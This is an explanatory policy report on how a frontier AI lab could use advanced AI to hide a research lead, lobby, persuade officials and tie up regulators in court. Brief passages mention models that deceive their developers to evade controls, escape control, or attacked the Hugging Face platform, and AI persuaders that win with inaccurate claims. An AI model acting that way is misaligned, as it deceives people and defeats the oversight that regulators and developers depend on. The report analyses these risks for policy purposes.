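All three laws leave large gaps for a company that wants to hide a lead. They don't require a lab to report that an internal model exists or how fast its research is going. The summaries concern only "catastrophic risk", which means an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack committed by the model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. Exceptional skill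 at lobbying or litigation would not count as a catastrophic risk.

The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. An intrusion that injures nobody counts only if it causes catastrophic harm, or if the model deceived its developer to get around its controls in a way that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Deception that an evaluation was designed to elicit does not count. IFP concludes that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose its models' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. A case like the Medicare one would probably fall outside the definition too.

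SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other staff keep their general right under California law to report violations. But a researcher who noticed that the lab's progress had doubled would have no violation to report, because the lab is allowed to keep that secret.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so lying is riskier for a company than staying silent. But the maximum fine is only 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company subject to the law's stricter duties. Illinois's audits may be a better safeguard, because an independent auditor will have to check each year whether a company follows its own framework. The auditor may have no reason to measure how far ahead the company is, though.

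The reports go to state agencies, which may pass incident reports on to the federal government. They could also be out of date soon after they arrive. If a lab's research ran at ten times normal speed, the lab would make 30 months of ordinary progress in the three months between summaries, and a month of progress even within a 72-hour deadline.

The EU AI Act could require a company to report a model before finishing it. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will cross the threshold for "systemic risk", which the Act presumes at 10^25 operations of training compute. But the Act largely exempts research and development done before a company puts a model on the European market. Its preamble also exempts models used only for internal processes under certain conditions, though it adds that models with systemic risk should always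 carry the relevant obligations. A lab that never meant to sell a model in Europe could therefore argue that it owed no notice. Any notice it did give would go to the Commission, not to its host government.

Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the US and the EU and found that most could be read to cover more than public or commercial release. A determined regulator could rely on that broader reading, but a company could contest it in court while continuing to use the model.

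No federal law closes these gaps yet. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would require confidential reports to the Commerce Department on catastrophic risks from internal use, and incident reports within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill from June, more directly addresses a hidden research lead. According to IFP, it would require developers to report an internal model that had shown, unprompted, the ability to materially accelerate or automate AI research.

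Representative Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two sponsors, is reworking the bill. Her version would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. The original bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as incident reporting. The new version would let stricter state laws stand, but Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

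### Making labs sell what they use

Cotra's proposal on Planned Obsolescence goes further than disclosure and would require a company to offer for sale every model it uses internally. Officials could then buy the same model and test it themselves. Under SB 53, the sale would also count as deployment, so the company would have to publish a transparency report. The company could no longer use a model for six months before anyone else had seen it.

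A rule requiring labs to sell the models they use themselves would be hard to write. Labs produce many intermediate versions of a model, and it is unclear which ones they would have to sell. A company could offer customers a version that refuses to help with hacking while its own staff used one that didn't, or set a price that nobody would pay. Buyers would also have less computing power than the lab. A government with the same model but a thousandth of the chips would know what the lab's AI could do but would be unable to match it.

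The more serious objection is that the rule would spread dangerous abilities. Google and Anthropic have both given safety or security reasons for holding models back. Under Cotra's rule, a company with a model too dangerous to sell would have to stop using it. Her post doesn't discuss this objection, but she could reply that such a model is dangerous inside the company as well. An Anthropic spokesperson similarly told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". But a ban on internal use could also keep the company from using the model to find and fix security holes before others exploited them.

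A narrower rule would avoid much of this problem. It could require a lab to notify an agency before using a model internally, and to let officials test the version its staff used. The lab could sell the model to the public later, after dealing with its most dangerous abilities. Officials would then know about the lab's lead without hacking tools going on public sale. Congress and independent testers would also need to use the model, to avoid the exclusive access that worries Forethought.

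Under either rule, someone outside the company would have to know which models it was running. The company could hide a model by leaving it off its list, and a checker could discover this only by comparing the list with the company's computing records.

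## Lobbying and persuasion with AI

A company that can't hide its models, or doesn't want to, can still try to shape the rules that apply to them. Companies lobbied long before AI, and the law mostly allows it. The important questions are how much a lab's AI would add to its lobbying, and when influence over a rule becomes control of it.

### What counts as regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which works mainly for the industry's benefit. A licensing rule, for instance, can keep new competitors out. Scholars now call this regulatory capture, although Stigler never used the phrase in his article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

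Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, give a stricter definition. In their account, capture means that a regulated industry, through its own deliberate action, consistently or repeatedly steers regulation to serve its interests instead of the public's. The term covers both the process and its outcome. Capture can happen in the text of a law or in the way officials apply it. Anyone who claims that an industry has captured a rule should therefore be able to:

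- say what the public interest is, in terms that others could refute;
- show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest;
- show that the industry wanted this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

By this standard, lobbying isn't capture if it fails or if the public also benefits from the change it wins. A regulator may also honestly agree with a company. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that regulated railroads, because the industry could make good use of the federal commission that enforced it. Carpenter and Moss point out that his letter, which scholars have often quoted as proof of capture, shows only what one interested observer expected.

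Officials who rely on a lab for technical knowledge are in a more ambiguous position. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), regard some industry participation as inevitable and desirable because AI regulators need the expertise. But *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that the dominant technology companies supplying it have their own interests. One of Wei's interviewees described a congressional hearing at which former officials, by then working for a cryptocurrency exchange, mixed useful information with points that suited their employer. Officials can manage this if they have someone else to ask, but they have no one else if only the lab has seen its best models.

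Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, the industry has reduced a rule's benefits, but the public is still better off than with no rule. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government dropped the rule or replaced it entirely. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is fairly common.

Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggests that one way to identify the public interest is to look at the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. This works poorly for AI because Congress has passed so few laws about it. If a lab's lobbying prevented a law, there would be no statute to compare the outcome with.

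### Finding a bill and rewriting it

A lab that wants to change a bill requiring it to submit to outside audits must first notice the bill. Broadband Breakfast reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. AI makes it easy to read all of the bills.

*Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (Nay, 2023) reports an early test of AI in lobbying. Nay gave an OpenAI model the titles and summaries of bills in Congress, along with companies' descriptions of their business, and asked whether each bill was relevant to the company. The model was right in 75.1% of 485 cases, compared with 70.9% for always answering "no" and 52.2% for the model's immediate predecessor. The test is now mainly of historical interest, because today's models are far more capable and can read whole bills.

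Cheap monitoring of bills probably helps small groups most, since large companies could already pay people to do it. Nay also thought AI might make lobbying more affordable for nonprofits and individual citizens. Someone still has to decide which bills are worth lobbying on.

Nay's 2022 model also drafted letters to the bills' sponsors. Its first letter for the drug company Alkermes supported a bill's plan to have Medicare negotiate drug prices. Nay then told the model to seek profitable changes to the bill and present them as serving broader purposes. The new letter proposed that the government consider the costs of research, manufacturing and marketing, while disguising the profit motive.

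A stronger model could be more useful in lobbying over the details that decide whom a law covers. SB 53's definition of "deploy", for example, leaves out models that a company uses only internally. Wei's interviewees described companies trying to weaken the EU AI Act by widening an exemption for open-source models and raising the compute threshold. A company's AI could work out how a hundred possible wordings would affect the company's models and its rivals'.

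Opponents could use a commercial model to search the same wordings for loopholes. But they wouldn't know what the lab's internal models can do or how the lab uses them, so they might not recognise the wording that mattered. At this step the lab's private information may give it a bigger advantage than its better AI. The lab still needs a legislator willing to introduce the amendment and colleagues who will vote for it.

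### Getting officials to listen

Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in January and February 2024 about how the industry influences US policy. They did not contact anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The table shows the channels of influence that came up most often in the 17 interviews.

| Channel | Interviews | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Frame the debate, for example as a race with China |
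| Advocacy | 13 | Meet officials privately, at dinners and at panels |
| Academic capture | 10 | Fund research and promote scholars who share their views |
| Information management | 9 | Withhold some facts about their systems and publicise others |
| Status | 7 | Benefit from officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Influence press coverage |

AI could write a separate briefing for each of the 535 members of Congress, drawing on the member's district and voting record. It could also produce economic estimates to order, like the one by CCIA's chief economist, who calculated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that this figure depends on the group's own assumptions. Critics could also use AI to check such estimates much faster than before.

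Officials wouldn't have any more time to read, so if every interest group sent a tailored briefing to each of the 535 members of Congress, staff would probably rely more on people they already knew than on well-written briefs. One interviewee told Wei that politicians feel obliged to meet lobbyists because refusing looks like a snub. That custom would break down if requests grew a hundredfold.

The fate of a Utah bill shows how much a letter's influence can depend on who sends it. HB 286, which would have made large AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents, cleared a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate.

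Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, built this sort of access over time and became close to President Trump. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

A lab with a visible lead in AI research would probably find it easier to get meetings with officials. Wei's interviewees thought some politicians wanted to be close to well-known technology executives, and industry figures already argue that only "builders" really understand AI. Officials also have reason to listen to a company whose products the economy needs, regardless of how good its lobbyists are.

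### Public comments

US agencies ask for public comments before they adopt most rules, and anyone can submit one. In 2017 bots disrupted the Federal Communications Commission's comment system during its debate on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. In 2019 Max Weiss reported that a bot had submitted machine-written comments to federal websites that were indistinguishable from human ones. Nay cites both cases. They predate today's language models, which can write thousands of distinct, plausible comments for very little money.

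Flooding an agency with comments has limited value because agencies have to consider the arguments, not the number of comments. It could still overload officials or make a fringe position seem popular. Only one of Wei's interviewees raised this tactic, and gave the mild example of many companies commenting on a voluntary federal framework for managing AI risk. If both sides flooded agencies with comments, agencies might start to discount them or demand proof of identity. Ordinary citizens would then lose influence, while a well-known company with a legal department would lose very little.

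### How well AI persuades

There is now strong evidence about how well AI persuades members of the public, but nobody has published a comparable test on legislators. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. Most of the team work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

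In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table shows how far each type of persuader moved opinion compared with that group.

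| Persuader | Preparation | Shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 crowd workers | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the topics a week ahead | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, using a tool built on the AI | 9.7 |
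| AI models | A prompt to persuade with information | About 13 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They had chosen the proposals themselves, and prizes went up to £1,000. Coaching gave them no statistically significant improvement over their earlier results. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

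The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It sent 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones, and participants could rarely tell them apart.

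The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence.

Most of the persuasive effect faded within months. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on political attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The researchers also offered participants in the donation experiment a new £1 bonus and found no remaining effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

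A lab that wanted to influence a vote this way would have to reach people shortly beforehand or keep talking to them. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would make the effect last. The chats on policy lasted a median of 14 minutes, but the participants were paid, and few voters would give an unknown campaign that much time.

Officials differ even more from the people in these experiments. They have advisers, parties and donors, they hear the other side, and they usually know who is paying the person trying to persuade them. A senator who finds a lab's argument convincing may still vote against the lab because voters at home are angry about data centres. The experiments used text chats between strangers, so they don't show how AI would compare with a lobbyist who has known the senator for ten years.

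The tested models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were on sale to the public, so a lab's opponents could use them too. If persuasion depends mainly on how many claims a reader can take in, a much stronger private model might add little, because reading speed is limited. This is a guess, since nobody outside the labs has tested unreleased models.

A company that runs a popular chatbot could also use it to influence public opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots each week, and that suppliers could decide which positions their models argue for. A lab could have its chatbot argue more strongly against an audit bill than for it, without buying advertisements. Rival chatbots and journalists who compared answers would limit this, though a small bias might go unnoticed for a long time.

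### Money in the 2026 midterms

AI companies and their executives used a more traditional form of influence, campaign spending, to back opposing sides in the November 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), favours a single national framework for AI over separate state laws. It raised more than $125 million in 2025, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*, from donors who included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First Action, which supports more government oversight of AI, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

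NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future supported won, with two races undecided at the time, as did 10 of the 17 Public First supported. It puts Leading the Future's spending at $54 million or more and Public First's at over $63 million.

The win rates are a poor guide to what the money achieved. Leading the Future gave most of its support to candidates who were already likely to win, according to WIRED reporting summarised in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Most of its candidates in close races lost. In South Carolina, two linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Senator Darline Graham, a Republican, who lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Trump had won the state by 18 points in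 2024.

Leading the Future's best-known success came in June, when Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary in the state. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. UA.News reports that Leading the Future concentrated on primaries because it thought money did more there to make candidates known and shape their views on AI. The Bores result only partly fits that theory, since the side that spent less won.

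Election spending can also influence legislators who don't appear in the election results. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an industry critic, told WIRED that the committee wanted to intimidate lawmakers out of supporting AI regulation. If it succeeded, some bills were never introduced, and the election results don't show how many.

One of Leading the Future's first two ads praised a Texas candidate for "promoting American technology investment" without mentioning AI directly (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). That may have been sensible, since two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good.

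Elon Musk's experience also suggests that political spending is weak against a strong national mood. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that he spent roughly $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. A lab that grew far richer through automated research could outspend any of these donors, but it would be trying to win over a public that already distrusts its industry.

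The committees that Scripps News examined used television, text messages and direct mail. The midterms are therefore evidence about conventional campaigning, but they don't show what a lab could do with thousands of AI agents talking to voters individually.

### The fight over state laws

The technology industry's main legislative goal has been preemption, a federal law that overrides state AI rules. Its supporters have had the president's backing but haven't got it through Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a June 2026 draft from two House members that would preempt state laws for three years. A letter opposing the draft was signed by 203 state lawmakers from 42 states. The proposed revision of the FRONTIER Act would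 override only weaker state laws.

The executive branch moved faster. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement on when federal rules displace state laws such as Colorado's. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

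Results in the states were mixed. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 even though CCIA had asked him to veto it. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 law with one that mostly requires notices, after Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued. EPIC said the change removed important safety and testing requirements.

Better drafting or more persuasive emails would hardly have reversed the 99–1 vote against preemption. The issue was prominent and many groups had already taken sides, so supporters of preemption lacked votes, which AI can't supply directly. AI could help a lab more with technical clauses that only a few staff members read. A lab that won many of these clauses could get much of what it wanted without winning a public fight.

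### Capture or responsible support

OpenAI and Anthropic also support some regulation and backed two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state.

Supporters can defend the companies' position in good faith. Few government offices have the staff to assess a frontier model, and private specialists could begin doing so sooner. Labs that already take precautions also have reason to want careless rivals to do the same. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that shut out competitors, and that many other groups threatened by AI, such as lawyers and media companies, might try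 to sway a central regulator.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, calling the companies' control of narrative and regulation a significant threat to the rule of law. On this reading, SB 813 would give the labs legal protection in return for checks by private bodies that might come to depend on the labs' business. One of Wei's interviewees suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that only their competitors have to spend more.

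In early 2024, most of Wei's interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI amounted to regulatory capture. They mainly feared weak regulation or none, and only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition. Much lobbying and three state laws have followed, so their view may be out of date.

A company is less likely to be acting from self-interest when it supports a rule that would force it to make costly changes to its own conduct. Anthropic's donations count somewhat in its favour, since the candidates it helped want rules that would bind Anthropic too. But such rules could also slow its rivals, and a company may gain politically from seeming responsible.

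Successive drafts of a bill would reveal more, especially with a record of who asked for each change. Wei and colleagues note that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public, so their private requests are better evidence of their positions than their press releases.

CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, told a December panel that the aim of preempting state AI laws was a harmonised national approach and not "preemption for its own sake" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). On the same panel, EPIC's director, Alan Butler, proposed that Congress match the strongest state protections. This would also give companies a common standard, so a group that turned it down would presumably object to the strictness of the rules as well as the differences between states, though it might sincerely believe that strict rules do harm.

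AI could make intent, the third part of Carpenter and Moss's test, harder to prove. When people plan a lobbying campaign, they leave emails, and a committee can question them under oath about what they remember. If a lab's AI planned the campaign, most of the evidence of what the company wanted might be prompts and logs on the company's own servers.

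## Litigation and legal strategy with AI

A company that fails to stop a rule in the legislature can still fight it in court. A frontier lab can already afford the best law firms, so AI would have to add something those firms can't provide, such as far more filings, better arguments or a wider search for gaps in the rules.

### How a company uses the law against its regulator

In the United States, a company can resist a rule in several ways, often at the same time:

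- It can challenge the regulator's authority, by arguing that the legislature never gave an agency the power to make the rule or that the rule violates the Constitution. Federal agencies have been more exposed to this since 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.
- It can choose the court. A company can usually sue a federal agency where the company is based, where the agency sits or where the dispute arose. AI could read every judge's past rulings to find the most favourable place.
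- It can ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that suspends the rule during the case. It has to show that it will probably win, that it would otherwise suffer harm that money couldn't repair later, and that a suspension would be fair and in the public interest.
- It can contest the facts. A federal agency has to answer the significant objections it receives during public comment, and a court can send a rule back if the agency ignored one. Comments written by AI could therefore also lay the ground for a lawsuit.
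- It can appeal, which may add a year or more.
- It can arrange its products, contracts and subsidiaries so that the rule doesn't cover them.

### What a delay is worth

A company can lose its case and still benefit if a court suspends the rule for long enough. Suppose a rule covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, and a court suspends it for a year. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI algorithms become roughly three times as efficient every year. By the end of that year, a lab could train a model as capable as the ones that first worried the regulator with about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, and the rule would not cover it. If algorithms improved at twice that pace, the model would need only about 1.1 × 10^25. The rule might still cover the lab's largest new models.

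Court delays can also make an inspection out of date. If a lab's research ran at ten times normal speed and a court delayed an inspection by three months, the lab's newest models would by then be 30 months of normal progress ahead of those the officials had asked to see.

Delay in court helps the company only while it can carry on as before. A defendant in an antitrust case usually can, and these cases can last for years. But if the company sues to overturn a new rule and the rule stays in force during the lawsuit, the company has to comply the whole time, so delay hurts it. The early decision on whether to block the rule with an injunction can therefore matter more than the final judgment.

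### xAI's suit against California

The clearest recent example is a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The law was enacted in September 2024, and xAI sued three days before it took effect on 1 January 2026. xAI called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the company relies on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, which protect free speech, property and due process.

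On 5 March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training-transparency law, criticising xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). The law firm Jones Walker points out that he found only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief, not that the law was constitutional. xAI appealed, and at a hearing on 18 November the appeal judges also seemed sceptical, citing recent decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change (Atkins, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, 2026).

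The law stayed in force, so xAI's suit had not delayed it by then. If Judge Bernal had granted the injunction, the law would already have been suspended for more than eight months.

As Judge Bernal's criticism suggests, a company that wants to keep its data secret may also have trouble proving how much disclosure would hurt it, and better legal writing can't solve that problem. The company can ask the court to seal the evidence, but the judge and the state's lawyers would still see it.

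A lawsuit can also influence a legislature without a ruling, as xAI's challenge to Colorado's AI law may have done alongside industry lobbying. Anthropic's suits, by contrast, challenge the federal government's blacklisting of the company rather than a general rule.

### How good AI is at legal work

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, has co-written three randomised trials of AI with law students, each using newer tools than the last. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and unevenly.

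In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, 127 students each did two tasks without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, a tool that looks up legal sources. Both tools substantially improved their work on four of the six tasks, according to LawNext (2025) and Michigan Law (2025). In the third trial, with about 100 students, AI raised overall performance by nearly 60%, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. GPT-4 and o1-preview are now several generations old, so the first two results probably understate what AI can do today. But all three trials tested how much AI helps students, which is very different from running a lawsuit against a government.

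Comparisons with experienced lawyers also favour AI on short questions. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI put 200 US legal research questions to lawyers, ChatGPT and three legal AI products. The AI products were more accurate overall. Legal Cheek (2025) reports that the lawyers did better on four of the ten question types, by nine points on average, especially when a question required judgment or covered several jurisdictions. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders in legal AI did not take part.

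Stanford University's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* (2026) describes a test in which 16 law professors wrote 40 contract-law questions that students might ask. In nearly 3,000 blind comparisons, they preferred the AI's answer over a colleague's 75% of the time. They flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful to students' learning, compared with 12% of the professors' answers.

AI does worse on whole legal assignments. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) collects the best scores on several legal benchmarks over time.

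| Benchmark | What the score measures | Earlier best | Best in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | Correct answers on legal reasoning | 64% (early 2023) | 89% |
| Legal Research Bench | Research tasks that meet every requirement | 48% (July 2026) | 55% |
| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | Complete legal assignments that meet every requirement | 7% (May 2026) | 25% |

Small errors add up over a long assignment. On Harvey's benchmark, one model met about 83% of the individual requirements. At that rate, it would meet all the requirements of a ten-requirement assignment about 16% of the time, assuming its errors were independent.

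Zhang and colleagues work for a company that makes legal benchmarks, though it did not make the three in the table. Most of the scores in the table come from Vals AI. The rise from 7% to 25% in five months suggests that a lab might soon hand over whole legal assignments to AI. For now, a lab using public models would need lawyers to check the models' work, though its unreleased models may be better.

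### A hundred times more filings

Suppose a company uses AI mainly to file more motions (requests for a ruling), and it files five a month against an agency. The agency has ten lawyers, who can each answer one motion a month, and the court decides five a month.

The company uses AI to file 500 motions a month. If a lawyer needs a day to check each one, the company needs about 25 lawyers, which it can easily afford. The agency doesn't use AI and can answer only ten motions a month.

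The agency can use AI too. If its tools also reduce the work to a day of checking per motion, its ten lawyers can answer 200 a month, and it needs 15 more lawyers to answer them all. Government lawyers may not be able to use AI this well yet, but some evidence suggests it can help on the public side. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which an AI tool made people faster and more accurate at reviewing debt cases where the defendant had not responded. The agency might not want to prepare its case on the servers of the company it is fighting, but it could use a rival company's model or an open-weight one.

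The court would then be the bottleneck. At five decisions a month, it would need more than eight years to decide one month's motions.

Zhang and colleagues report that non-prisoner civil cases in 89 federal districts rose by 29% between fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2025. Cases with a party who had no lawyer rose from 22,234 to 41,377, while cases in which everyone had a lawyer rose by 21%. Self-representation grew most in several kinds of case that require long complaints, which fits with AI making drafting easier, though Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have proved the cause.

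Judges can protect themselves from a flood of filings by limiting the length of briefs, combining related cases, deciding one motion and applying the answer to the rest, or requiring permission for further filings. In one New York case, Judge Ho restricted a plaintiff's further motions and any related suits in other federal district courts. When the plaintiff filed a flurry of motions anyway, nearly all with signs of AI fabrication, the judge granted the defendants' request for sanctions, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026).

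Courts also punish invented citations. In another New York case, 14 of the 60 cases cited in a lawyer's brief did not exist. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that Judge Failla entered judgment against the lawyer's client in February 2026 and ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in October. She objected to this lawyer's repeated failure to check AI output, not to lawyers using AI.

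The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court cases involving AI hallucinations in filings. It recorded 574 in US courts in the first half of 2026, more than the 526 in all of 2025, according to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026). About 60% involved people representing themselves. These counts are weak evidence about a lab, which could pay lawyers to check every citation, and they don't measure the share of AI-assisted filings that contain errors.

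After these measures, the company would file about as many motions as before. It would do better to have its AI write a hundred versions of one brief and file the best.

### Rehearsing in front of an artificial judge

To find the best version of a legal argument, a company could test each one on AI models acting as judges and get answers in minutes instead of waiting years for a ruling. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar set-up, in which AI advocates of differing ability argue before 20 model configurations that act as judges.

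But AI judges may not decide as human judges do. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model, while the defendant's personal qualities had some influence on the judges. In a later experiment on which jurisdiction's law should apply, AI models followed the rules without mistakes and human judges were inconsistent, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

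*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared people with 26 models on 25 questions about whether behaviour was legally reasonable. The models' answers were broadly similar to people's, but they varied less and favoured governments and corporations more. A company that rehearsed with these models could therefore overestimate its chances with a real judge or jury, though newer models may imitate human judges better.

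AI could also influence real judges through the tools they use. Surveys suggest that most federal judges use AI in some way. If a judge's AI research assistant ran on a model made by a company in the case, the other side would have good reason to object. Judge Edith Jones of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has written that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment" (LegalTech Monitor, 2026).

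### What limits a legal campaign

Judges tend to defer to the executive on national security, which is the ground a government would probably give for inspecting or halting a dangerous model. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and gave substantial weight to the government's security concerns. TikTok lost despite having plenty of money and excellent lawyers, and it stayed available in the United States mainly because President Trump chose not to enforce the law.

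Legislatures can also change the law after a company wins. If a court rules that an agency lacked the power to make a rule, Congress can grant it that power. A constitutional ruling is much harder to reverse, which is one reason xAI's case matters beyond training data. Congress could take years to respond, and the company would benefit from its win in the meantime.

### Lawful paths that nobody has closed

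A company's legal skill would probably matter more outside the courtroom. In court, a judge limits how much each side can file, hears the opponent's reply and decides the case. A company that finds a lawful way around a rule doesn't need a judge's permission, and a case begins only if someone notices and objects.

Labs already have some legal ways to withhold information. AB 2013 requires training-data summaries only for systems available to the public in California, so a lab doesn't have to publish one for a model it uses only internally. Contracts can also keep information from the public, as Anthropic's right to redact METR's assessment did. An AI could search thousands of state, federal and foreign provisions for combinations that no human lawyer would have time to check. The tests of AI's legal ability described above did not measure this skill.

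Lawmakers can close some loopholes in advance. SB 53, for example, adds up the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, so a lab can't avoid the stricter duties by splitting itself into small companies. A broad standard, such as a duty to take reasonable care, is harder to avoid than an exact threshold, though companies and regulators may argue for years about what the standard requires. Legislative staff could use AI to look for loopholes in a bill before a vote.

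The company would still have an advantage, because it needs to find only one gap in a law, while the drafters have to find them all. Closing a gap also takes time. AB 2013, for example, took effect 15 months after California enacted it.

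## Acting first and becoming indispensable

A company can look for gaps in a rule and stay within the law. It can also go ahead where the law is unclear or forbids what it wants, leaving officials to either accept the result or undo it. Scholars of international conflict call this a fait accompli, a change that someone makes without permission and that others find harder to undo than to accept.

### How states take territory

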